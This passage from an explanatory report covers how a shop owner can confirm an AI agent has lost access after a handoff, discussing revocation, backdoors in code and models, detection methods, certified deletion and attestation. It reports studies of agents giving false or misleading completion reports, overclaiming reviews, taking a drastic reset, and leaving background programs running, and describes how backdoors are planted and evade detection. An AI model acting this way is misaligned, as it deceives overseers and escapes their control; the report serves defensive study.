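A list of current permissions isn't enough to apply any of these rules. Suppose the coordinator has authorized the worker to read orders, and the worker then receives a second grant, either from an owner or from the coordinator again. The list of permissions is the same in both cases. Once the owner withdraws the coordinator's grant, though, the worker should keep its access if the second grant came from an owner and lose it if the grant came from the coordinator.

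*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a system must remember to handle such cases. Without revocation, the system needs one yes-or-no entry per agent for each permission, or about 10 bits for ten agents. With revocation, it may need an entry for every possible arrow, or about 100 bits, because each of the ten agents has ten possible grantors (the owner and the nine other agents). Even for 1,000 agents, the record would be only about 125 kilobytes, so storage is no obstacle. Allowing each agent only one grantor would shrink the record, but then B couldn't have authorized the worker separately.

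They also tested whether language models make the right decision after a revocation. Each test paired two invented histories that had the same current permissions, later revocation and final request. The correct answer was to allow the request in one history and refuse it in the other. A model had to get both right, so one that always refused would score zero.

| What the model received | Model | Pairs answered correctly |
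|---|---|---|
| A short extract from the history | Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Mistral Small 4 | 0 to 2 of 16 each |
| The extract and a trusted decision on the request | The same four | 15 or 16 of 16 each |
| A short extract | GPT-5.6 | 0 of 32 |
| The full history | GPT-5.6 | 30 of 32 |
| Notes that the model had kept itself | Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 | 57 and 61 of 96 |
| An exact record of the grants | Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 | 94 and 88 of 96 |

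The results with extracts reveal little about the models' reasoning. GPT-5.6 received identical extracts for both histories in each pair, so it could not tell the histories apart. The trusted decision gave the models the answer, so they only had to follow it.

The test with the models' own notes is closer to what a working agent does. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 rewrote their notes after every eight events, without knowing what the later revocation or request would be. Some notes kept a delegated grant but left out the earlier grant it depended on, even though an exact record would always have fit in the space allowed. Models could also answer incorrectly when their notes were good. In the tests involving expired grants, Gemma's notes passed Choi and colleagues' checks for 30 pairs, but it answered only 15 of those pairs correctly.

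In separate runs, Choi and colleagues tested Qwen3.6 with and without a gate that checked each action against a trusted record of the grants before it reached the model's tools. The model's decisions were equally poor in both cases, with eight unauthorized attempts in each. The gate blocked all eight attempts, whereas all eight took effect without it.

The tests used invented cases and only a few models, and newer models would presumably keep better notes. But no model can recover a grantor's name that is missing from everything it has. It is safer for a new owner to rely on the original grants when deciding which helpers to keep, because the coordinator's summary of who can do what may omit details the owner needs.

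### Jobs that a spared worker has already accepted

When Owner A withdraws the coordinator's grant, the worker may be halfway through a job from the coordinator, such as sending 200 customers a discount code. VERA's rule spares the worker because of B's grant, but doesn't settle whether it should finish the job. Zhu and Wang argue that shutting down a shared worker would stop valid work for B, while letting it carry on unchanged could let it use A's withdrawn authority while appearing to act under B's.

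## Can what the agent built be trusted after the handoff?

Suppose the owners have decided which helpers keep working, and every service now rejects every credential the agent ever had. The shop still runs on code the agent wrote and machines it configured. It may also use a model the agent trained, for example to flag orders that look fraudulent. If any of these contains a backdoor, whoever knows about it can still affect the shop without logging in.

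Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, argued in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that having someone read the code isn't enough. Compilers are programs that translate source code, which people can read, into instructions that a computer can run. Thompson described a compiler that adds a hidden way in whenever it translates the login program, and passes this behavior on whenever it translates a new version of itself. Someone could then read the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong.

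Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's moral: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Thompson added that the same thing could happen in other tools that handle programs, and even in hardware, where it would be harder to detect. His rule is impossible to follow literally, because nobody builds a shop's software, compiler and processor alone. Later work has looked for weaker conditions under which an owner can trust someone else's program.

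### Checking that a program matches its source

One safeguard is the reproducible build. Developers remove everything that makes two builds of the same program differ, such as timestamps, so that anyone who uses the same source code and tools gets an identical file. The shopkeeper can then ask an independent party to build the shop's software and compare the result with what is running. If the two differ, something other than the published source went into one of them.

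This assumes that at least one builder has clean tools. If everyone uses the same altered compiler, they all get the same altered file and comparing the files shows no difference, so Thompson's problem remains.

David Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, deals with the compiler itself. He presented it in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) and at greater length in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010). In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built from its own source code, it has three steps:

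1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler.
2. Use the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the outcome with the suspect compiler's program file.

The file from step 1 will look different from the suspect compiler, because two compilers rarely translate code in the same way. But it should behave identically, so the file from step 2 should match the suspect compiler exactly. If it does, the suspect compiler contains only what its source code describes.

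The second compiler can have faults, as long as it translates this source code correctly and doesn't contain a matching alteration. The method also requires the complete source code and a compiler that gives the same output every time. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under its assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the widely used GCC.

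Both replies establish that a program matches its source code, which makes reading the source worthwhile again, but they don't show that the source is harmless. Harmful source code is the larger worry for the shop, since the agent wrote the source itself and probably used an ordinary compiler.

### A backdoor from a trusted maintainer

Thompson's lecture opens by suggesting that trusting the people who wrote a program may matter more than trusting a claim that it contains no hidden malicious code. The case of XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools included in most versions of Linux, shows how such trust can be misplaced. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021, did useful work for about two years and became one of the project's maintainers. In early 2024, the project released two versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, with a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands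 on affected systems through the remote-login service.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoored versions had mainly reached test editions of Linux. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advised users to go back to an earlier, uncompromised version.

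Changing every password on an affected machine would not have helped, because the backdoor didn't use the owner's passwords. Reproducible builds would have been only a partial defense. Part of the backdoor was in the packaged releases but not in the public source repository, so comparing the two could have exposed it. But two people who each built the program from the packaged release could have produced identical files that both contained the backdoor.

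The case also suggests that an author's good record is limited evidence that the author can be trusted. An agent might write thousands of harmless lines and one harmful one, and a reviewer who saw only the harmless lines would learn little about whether the harmful one exists.

### Devices that stayed compromised after repair

An owner takes over more than source code. Three manufacturers of security devices have had to consider whether an intruder's changes could survive a repair. The intruders in these cases were human, and the owners had far more help than a shopkeeper would.

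Barracuda sells a device that filters a company's email. In May 2023, it discovered that intruders had been exploiting a flaw in the device since at least October 2022, and it sent a patch to all the devices within a day or so. But some compromised devices continued to show malicious activity. On June 6, Barracuda told customers to replace affected devices immediately, whatever patch they had installed, and it supplied the replacements free. About 5% of active devices had shown known signs of compromise. In August, the FBI warned that the patches had been ineffective and also advised isolating and replacing the devices.

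The Ivanti case concerned a stronger remedy, the factory reset, which is meant to return a device to its original state. Ivanti makes gateways that staff use to reach a company's network from outside. In February 2024, CISA and its partner agencies reported a laboratory test showing that an intruder might keep full control of a gateway after a reset. They also found that Ivanti's tool for detecting unauthorized changes could miss a compromise, and they advised owners to assume that a skilled intruder could stay dormant on a reset device for any length of time.

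Ivanti disagreed about the practical risk. It knew of no customer whose device had stayed compromised after a reset and the security updates, and it believed that an intruder who tried this remotely would lose the connection. Both accounts may be right, because a laboratory test can show that something is possible without showing that it has happened. But the test still gives owners less reason to trust a reset, and the inspection tool couldn't restore that trust.

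Fortinet reported in April 2025 that intruders had left a file link on some of its firewalls, and that the link survived the updates that fixed the flaws they had used to get in. It gave them read-only access to the devices' files, possibly including their configurations. Once Fortinet knew about the link, further updates were enough to remove it. Fortinet also advised affected customers to treat the whole configuration as potentially compromised.

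A patch closes the route an intruder used, but it removes what they left behind only if the manufacturer knows about it. Similarly, an owner who repairs an agent's known mistakes can miss anything they haven't found. This is a reason to rebuild compromised machines, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did after the July 2026 incident.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A trained model is harder to inspect than a program because it consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, with no source code to explain them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors in models are undetectable if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

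Their example is a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can test the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company might have kept a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly so that the model approves it. These altered applications would be so rare in ordinary data that testing would almost certainly miss them.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. If *D* is any test whose running time grows only as a power of the model's size, *h* is an honest model and *h′* is a backdoored one, then

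|Pr[*D*(*h*) = "backdoored"] − Pr[*D*(*h′*) = "backdoored"]|

must be negligibly small. In other words, the test raises the alarm about equally often for both.

| What the inspector has | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
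| All the weights and training data | A simple network trained by a method called Random Fourier Features | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| All the weights and training data | A simple network of another common type, with random first-layer weights | A statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard |

In the second and third results, the dishonest trainer uses the correct data and training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers, so auditing the data and training code would find nothing.

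These two results cover networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe them as a proof of concept. The first result is much broader but assumes that the inspector can't look inside the network. The researchers don't settle whether the second and third kinds of backdoor would survive further training, but they prove that any network can be rewritten, at about the same size, so that standard further training leaves it unchanged. An owner therefore can't assume that a little retraining will remove a backdoor.

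They discuss two defenses that don't require finding the backdoor. The owner could supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. That suits an owner who knows exactly how to train the model and only lacks computing power, but the shopkeeper presumably hired the agent for its expertise. The owner could instead add random noise to every input, which cancels small malicious changes to the input. This fails if the changes are larger than the owner expected, and too much noise makes the model useless.

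### Do the November 2026 lattice results matter here?

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and finding short distances between its points can be extremely hard. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems much faster than expected. This might seem to undermine the second result in the table.

The new attack works on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns that make encryption more efficient. Ryan explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the best practical attacks had essentially ignored those patterns, while the new one exploits them. For a lattice of size *n* with a fixed number of structured components, the running time is about *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) reports in its *Initial Assessment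 of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better conventional attack on mainstream lattice systems of either kind. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for relying on unstructured lattices.

The backdoor proof relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have any special structure. It uses the problem, from *Continuous LWE* (2020), of telling pure random noise from noise that hides a faint repeating pattern. *Continuous LWE* proves that an efficient solution, together with a quantum computer, would also solve hard problems on lattices in general. An algorithm limited to structured lattices doesn't provide such a solution, so Goldwasser and colleagues' assumption still appears sound. Even if it failed, the other two results would stand, because they rely on different assumptions.

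### Backdoors installed through training data

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a newer and more encouraging result about an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Each label marks whether an example should trigger the hidden behavior. Training a model to recognize the triggering examples is a way of learning the rule that separates them from the rest, so a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way either.

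Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be unlearnable.

The proof excludes attackers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers, so it doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues. It also excludes training inputs designed around the secret. An agent that trained the shop's fraud model by itself could have used any of these methods. The defender also needs examples known to set off the backdoor, which a new owner who only suspects a backdoor doesn't have. Kaneko's result is more useful after an incident, when the owner has some examples and wants to find the rest.

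### How well detection works

Anthropic's 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents" describes language models trained to behave badly when a particular trigger appeared. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. Later research has focused on detection, with mixed results.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a multi-year program run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, which produced two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the inspector has other models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backward from the model to find the input that sets off the backdoor. It was arguably more successful in the program's contests, but it needs much more computing.

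The program also found that clean models can have "natural" trojans, accidental shortcuts that act much like a planted backdoor and cause false alarms. Detectors tended to overfit to the models their developers had tuned them on, and often failed on other kinds. Reese and colleagues list models with more than about seven billion weights, as well as agents, among the areas the program did not properly cover. They regard large language models as an unsolved problem.

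Three more recent methods give an idea of current performance. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorize the examples used to poison them. The scanner prompts the model to reproduce some of these examples, picks out recurring phrases, and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model. It needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger.

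*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which the model inserts particular content whenever it does a certain task, without needing a secret trigger. For example, a shop's model might recommend one supplier in every product description. The method uses 141 tasks to compare the model with the original it was trained from. It picks the three tasks where the two models' predictions differ most, then looks for phrases that only the newer model keeps repeating.

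The third, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), examines how further training changed the weights of small language models.

| Method | Backdoored models it caught | Clean models it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, on backdoors with a fixed response | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| *Localize-and-Detect* | 56 of 108, with the right task identified | 1 of 30 |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, corrected version | All in the run, which had 50 suspect models | 0 of 6 |

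The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which summarizes the scanner's technical paper, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026). The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. When the hidden behavior was to write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

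The samples of clean models are small. A method with a true false-alarm rate of about 20% would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms across 13 clean models. The corrected weight method replaced one that had flagged two of the six clean models only because their developers had trained them at a different speed.

Suppose the shopkeeper thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent's model has a backdoor. If both methods work as well as they did in tests, that chance falls to a little over 1% when Microsoft's scanner finds nothing, and to about 5% when *Localize-and-Detect* finds nothing. Either result is useful reassurance for a small shop, but only about the kind of backdoor that the method looks for.

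*Localize-and-Detect* also depends on its list of tasks, much as a credential check depends on the inventory. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method missed 100 of the 108 poisoned models. Searching every task closely, instead of a shortlist of three, gave worse results. That search flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and identified the right task in only 16 of the poisoned ones. The method did better on more effective attacks, catching 45 of the 53 in which the model inserted the content at least 60% of the time.

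Backdoors triggered by a subject rather than a fixed phrase seem particularly hard to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter was left to write freely, and only one of 512 samples had anything to do with the backdoor. A scanner that relied on such samples alone would have had very little evidence. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor made the model do when they tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

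Recognizing a trigger also doesn't mean one can disable it. In models with 1 and 8 billion weights, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal signals that identified a trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the behavior that followed. Suppressing certain other signals did stop that behavior. Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods can weaken a backdoor but can't guarantee its removal.

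### What stays in memory, skills and settings

An agent can also influence the shop through text and settings. The helper that answers customers' emails may use the builder's notes, saved procedures (often called skills) and configuration. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that update themselves from experience. It describes four kinds of things an agent can carry forward: the model's weights, its memory, its tools and skills, and its workflows.

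These traces can do harm even if nobody meant them to. Suppose the builder noted during testing that refunds needed no approval, which was true that week because no real money was involved. The helper later reads the note and treats it as a standing rule. Chen and colleagues argue that this is a typical way for a harmless record to become unsafe, because reuse gives it more authority than it had when someone wrote it.

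Deleting the note afterward leaves the rule in place, and the helper may have passed the rule on to other agents. An owner would have to trace everything derived from the note. In the 683 papers surveyed, most of the work on defenses deals with what gets into an agent's memory, what the agent retrieves from it, and how to contain the damage. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on repairing derived records, or on whether a problem returns once the agent starts learning again.

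They also distinguish permission to store something from permission to act on it. The shopkeeper could keep the builder's notes as a record of its work but stop the helper from using them as instructions.

### Inspect, rebuild or isolate

| Option | Main cost | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect what the agent built | An expert's time for code, and computing time for models | Whether the inspector missed something, or no efficient test could find it |
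| Rebuild from trusted sources | New machines or software, retraining and lost business | Whether the sources, tools, data and new builder are sound |
| Isolate it and keep using it | Lost features and continuing supervision | Whether a backdoor can do harm through the access it still has |

Inspection often takes the fewest resources. In *Localize-and-Detect*, generating the suspect model's answers for three tasks takes about seven minutes on one high-end processor. Inspection makes most sense when the owner has something to compare against, such as an independent build or the original model. It works badly as the only defense against a builder who may have expected it, and Microsoft recommends its scanner as one component among several.

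Rebuilding removes changes that nobody knows about, unless the owner brings them back. If the shopkeeper reuses the agent's code, old configuration files or the helper's memory on new machines, any backdoor in them comes too. The order history has to move across, but the new system can treat it purely as data. For a small shop, replacing the code may cost less than having an expert examine every line. Retraining a large model would cost far more, and reusing the agent's training data could bring back a backdoor that came from the data.

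Isolation limits what any backdoor that may exist can do. The shopkeeper could block the shop's software from contacting any outside address except the payment company and a few others, and let the fraud model flag orders but not approve refunds. This would stop the software from sending customer data to an unknown server, but the model could still let a fraudulent order through, because it still decides which orders to flag.

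The owner can combine these options, for example by replacing the code, isolating the model and inspecting the settings. But the shopkeeper probably used an agent because hiring a programmer was too expensive, and may well ask another agent to rebuild the code. The new code would be free of anything the first agent hid, but the shopkeeper would have to decide whether to trust the second agent.

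## Can an agent prove that it has kept no copy?

Replacing the shop's code doesn't remove the first agent's saved notes, which contain the administrator password, a list of customers and a description of how the shop's systems fit together. Suppose the shopkeeper asks the agent to delete the notes, and it replies that it has.

An agent could copy its notes to another computer before deleting them. Copying a file doesn't change it, and the duplicate works as well as the original. A dishonest agent that deletes one of two copies can therefore send anything an honest agent could send after deleting its only copy, such as a signed statement or a picture of an empty folder. *Proofs of No Intrusion* (Goyal and Raizes, 2025) gives the same reason why nobody can detect data theft from the data alone: "a perfect copy leaves no evidence". A record of the agent's network traffic might reveal a copy,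 but that evidence comes from outside the agent.

Encrypting the notes doesn't solve the problem. Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion*, point out that the key may leak later, or someone may break the encryption. In any case, the agent had to read the notes to use them.

An honest agent can also be wrong about what it has deleted. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests cases in which a user tells an agent a private code and the agent later repeats it in a summary. Deleting the original message doesn't delete the summary, which the agent can still read in a later session. A filter that stops the agent from writing the code down again doesn't remove the summary either.

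*FORGETMENOT* (2026) examined whether commercial AI agents still revealed personal details after a user had deleted everything in their memory. In one set of tests, the leakage rate after deletion ranged from 2.2% for Copilot to 18.1% for Replika, with ChatGPT at 14.5%. The details included health conditions and experiences of harassment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that most research on deletion is about removing data's influence from a model's weights, and much less is about deleting data from an agent's stored memory. It also cites work showing that a malicious provider can secretly keep data and still pass a check meant to confirm its deletion.

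There are a few special cases in which someone can prove more than this, but the conditions are strict.

### Filling a device's memory

One method works on small devices with a known amount of memory. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a protocol for sensors and similar equipment:

1. The owner's computer sends the device enough random data to fill all its writable memory.
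2. The device sends the same data back.
3. The owner's computer sends the program that the device should run from now on.
4. The device confirms that it has received the program.

Suppose the shop's agent programmed a label printer with four megabytes of memory and left a 128-bit key on it. To keep the key, the printer would have to leave out 128 bits of the random data and guess them in step 2. Its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 2¹²⁸, which is effectively zero. In general, a device that keeps *k* bits of old data has at most a 2⁻ᵏ chance of passing. The test works even if the owner doesn't suspect that the key exists.

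The small program that receives and returns the data has to be in read-only memory, so that software cannot alter it. The hardware must be unmodified, because a hidden extra memory chip would defeat the test. The device also must not communicate with anyone else during the test. Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues note in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that a device that can get its answers from another computer passes such tests trivially. Preventing this may require jamming the device's radio or putting it in a metal enclosure that blocks signals.

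Bursuc and colleagues replace full isolation with a time limit. The owner's computer fills the device's memory with data, then requests randomly chosen blocks and measures how quickly each reply arrives. A helper far enough away couldn't supply the answers in time. A second version saves bandwidth by sending only a short seed, from which the device computes the data. The researchers proved that the first version works and that the second erases all but a small part of the memory.

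This would work for the label printer, but not for the agent that programmed it. The agent runs on rented computers, where it may be able to get more storage, and it needs a network connection to do its work. Even for the printer, the proof covers only what is on the device at the time. If the printer sent the key to another computer last week, erasing the printer's memory today does not erase that copy.

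### Quantum encryption with certified deletion

Quantum physics offers a different approach because nobody can, in general, make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) describes a scheme that makes encrypted data behave more like a locked safe. Someone who returns a safe without ever having had the key has given up any chance of reading its contents. Returning an ordinary encrypted file doesn't prove this, because the person may have kept a copy to open if they later get the key.

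The sender encodes random bits in quantum particles such as photons, choosing setting A or B at random for each one. Measuring a photon with the setting the sender used gives the right bit, while measuring it with the other gives a random result and destroys the original bit.

| | Photons prepared with setting A | Photons prepared with setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Hide the message | Check the deletion |
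| Receiver measures with A | Correct bits, which will unlock the message once the key arrives | Random results, so the check fails |
| Receiver measures with B | Random results, and the original bits are lost | Correct bits, so the check succeeds |

To delete the message, the receiver measures every photon with setting B and sends the results to the sender, who checks only the photons prepared with that setting. The receiver doesn't know which ones those are, so it can't report the right results for them while leaving the others unmeasured. If it measures 20 of the check photons with the wrong setting, its chance of reporting all 20 correctly is about one in a million.

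The message *m* goes to the receiver in the form

*c* = *m* ⊕ *H*(*r*) ⊕ *u*

where *r* is the string of bits in the A photons, *H* is a hash function that condenses them, *u* is a further random string and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. The key includes *u* and the list of settings. Because of the hash, a receiver that saved a few bits of *r* would still learn essentially nothing about *m*, even with the key.

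The scheme works only if the receiver doesn't get the key until it has sent the deletion results, which rules out most of what an agent would need to prove. Broadbent and Islam explain that a receiver with both the key and the encrypted message could read the message without disturbing it, and then produce a convincing proof of deletion. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) describes a similar problem in public-key versions, where a dishonest receiver can read the secret and still produce a valid certificate. The shop's agent could therefore certify that it had deleted an encrypted backup it had stored but never opened, but not the administrator password, which it had to know to log in.

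The technology is also at an early stage. Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi (2023), in *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion*, carried out the first laboratory demonstration, using single photons. In the simplest version, 0.96% of the measurements were wrong, well below the 11% at which the scheme stops working. But no fully practical memory for quantum states existed, so the receiver had to decide whether to read or delete the message as it arrived. Chung and colleagues have since developed a theoretical scheme that can approach one quantum particle per bit for long messages, while earlier schemes with comparable guarantees needed many. Neither advance helps with a secret that the agent has already read.

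### Secrets created inside sealed hardware

A third method is to ensure that the party giving up access never has the secret. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that runs a program in isolation, so that even the computer's administrator can't read or change what the program is doing. The TEE can also issue an attestation, a signed statement identifying the program it is running.

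In 2024, developers from Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, a group that works on the Ethereum blockchain, used a TEE to give an AI agent sole control of a Twitter account and an Ethereum wallet. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates the launch to October 29. The roles were the reverse of the shop's, because people were trying to show that they had handed over their access to an AI. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains that no one can verify a developer's promise to forget a password, since anyone who has seen a password could have copied it.

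For the wallet, the program simply created the private key inside the TEE and never sent it out. The Twitter account was more difficult because it already existed and its developers knew the password. They gave the program the login details for the Twitter account and an email account, and it then took over both:

1. It checked that the email account had no recovery options, and replaced the password with one it had generated inside the TEE.
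2. It logged in to Twitter through a web browser that it operated itself and replaced that password too.
3. It linked Twitter to the email account it now controlled, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
4. It created a new access token for the agent to use when posting.

The TEE produced the attestation right after the password change. The attestation contained the Twitter account's name, which the program was written to include only after it had taken control of the account.

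| What the developers wanted to show | What the attestation covered | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| The published program was running unaltered | A fingerprint of the whole software image, which anyone could compare with the published code | Whether Intel's hardware and signing keys were sound, and whether the code had a flaw nobody had noticed |
| Nobody else could log in | The program had completed its steps for taking over the accounts | Whether Twitter or the email provider could let someone back in |
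| The AI wrote the posts | The program that ran the agent and stored its memory | Whether OpenRouter, an outside service, passed the agent's requests to the right model and returned its answers faithfully |
| The developers could not interfere | The software had no administrator login | They could still turn the machine off |

The exclusive control was also designed to be temporary. After seven days, the program would print the account credentials in a log so that the developers could recover the account. The attestation covered this feature too, because it was part of the published program.

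The second row matters most for a handoff. The program's developers listed ways into the Twitter account, and the program closed each one. But an attestation, like a test of the shop's inventory, can't show that the list was complete. It also covers only the computer that issues it. Nous Research suggests that platforms such as Twitter could run part of their own login systems in TEEs, so that attestations would cover those parts too.

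A sealed program could also be the intermediary that holds the shop's payment key, and the shopkeeper could check its attestation. The program would have to get the key directly from the payment company, because anyone who passed it along could keep a copy. If the model ran elsewhere, as it did in the Twitter experiment, any password in the text the agent sent to it would leave the TEE.

### Having a key and being the only one who has it

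An agent can prove that it can use the shop's signing key by signing a message that the shopkeeper chooses. The signature doesn't show how many others could have signed the message. According to *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2023), it doesn't even show that the agent knows the key, because a trusted execution environment (TEE) might hold the key and sign only certain messages for the agent.

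Kelkar and colleagues give the example of a voter, Alice, whose voting key is in a TEE that will sign only ballots for Bob. She can pass an ordinary test of whether she has the key, but she can't vote for anyone else. This lets her sell her vote, because the buyer can be sure she won't break the deal. *Liquefaction* (2024) describes earlier work that applied similar restrictions to logins for email, online payments and social media.

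To rule this out, Kelkar and colleagues designed proofs that someone has "complete knowledge" of a key and can use it for anything. The key must pass unencrypted through hardware where the person giving the proof can read it. In one version, a TEE runs a program that reveals the key to its user and attests that it has done so. The other version uses a cryptocurrency-mining chip, which accepts only unencrypted data, to solve a puzzle within a time limit. Solving the puzzle almost certainly exposes the key to whoever controls the chip.

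After a handoff, the shopkeeper could use a proof of complete knowledge to confirm that the agent had handed over the whole signing key instead of limited use of it. But the agent might still have a copy, since anyone who can read a key can copy it. The proof also establishes only that "some entity" has complete knowledge, and Kelkar and colleagues note that this may be whoever runs the hardware instead of the person giving the proof. Evidence that nobody has a copy requires keeping the key sealed from the moment it is created.

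Both arrangements depend on the hardware. Kelkar and colleagues report that researchers found several serious flaws in SGX, an Intel TEE, and that Intel later patched them. Such flaws can let an attacker fake attestations. The Twitter experiment used a different Intel TEE, TDX, but relied on the same kind of signed attestation.

### How far to trust the agent's word

Without any of these arrangements, the shopkeeper may have only the agent's statement that it has deleted the notes. A case from February 2026 shows that such a statement can be wrong even when the agent seems to be trying to help. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a group of agents email accounts, lasting memory and broad control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

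A researcher emailed a made-up password to Ash, an agent she did not own, and asked it to keep the secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved this twice, and Ash went ahead.

The reset removed Ash's access to its email but did not delete the message. Ash had deleted its local setup, which it mistook for the place where the secret was stored. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website and then had to reinstall the software by hand. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could simply have asked the researcher to change her password.

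Two other cases are relevant to a handoff. When a researcher asked an agent called Jarvis to list every email from the past 12 hours, it listed six, then found 18 when asked to check again. Another agent, Ash, responded to a request to monitor a file by starting two background programs that would run forever, then announced that the setup was complete. The programs were running, as Ash said, but an owner who read only the announcement would not have known that there was something to turn off.

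Shapira and colleagues designed the study to find failures, not to measure how common they are. The agents were early prototypes, and the researchers had not followed the security recommendations for the software they used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the false reports as a failure of self-monitoring, in which the agent never checked its claim against the state of the system. People often make such checks out of habit, but developers have to build them into an agent.

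*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses "false success" for cases in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the system's records show otherwise. In AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of the failures among agents that explicitly reported when they were done. In another test, tau2-bench, the rate was 44% to 52% when the agent acted alone and 3% when an independent process could check its actions. Language models asked to judge the reports were not a good substitute for that process, because they took confident wording as evidence that the agent had finished.

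*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents reviews to carry out and recorded which files they opened. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The shopkeeper's situation is similar, because an agent that says it has searched all its files for passwords may not have opened some of them.

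Agents sometimes understate their progress. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) asked agents at several points in a task which stage they had reached. For the five systems that did worst in the middle of a task, 82% to 90% of the wrong mid-task answers named a stage the agent had already passed, and the rest claimed that it had finished. In one version of the test, GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, was right every time in the middle of a task but only 48.1% of the time on completion. An agent that wrongly says it is still deleting files wastes the shopkeeper's time, but that is less serious than a false claim to have finished, which may leave a password behind.

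None of these studies asked an agent to give up access, so their percentages don't apply directly to a handoff. They mostly measure carelessness, and an agent that wanted to keep a copy would have a further reason to misreport. The agent's word still has some value because the shopkeeper can check each item it admits keeping, but its claim to have kept nothing else deserves much less weight.

### What rotation can do instead

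The shopkeeper usually doesn't need proof that the agent deleted its copies of passwords and keys, because a complete rotation makes every copy useless.

The rest of the notes are harder to deal with. They may record which supplier stores the backups, or which staff member can approve a large refund by phone. The shopkeeper could change some of this, but reorganizing the whole shop just to make the notes out of date probably wouldn't be worth it.

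Rotation can't take back the customer records that the agent has read either, so the best protection has to come before the handoff. The agent could build and test the shop with invented customers, and the shopkeeper could load the real list after the agent's access has ended.

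## What evidence would show that no access remains?

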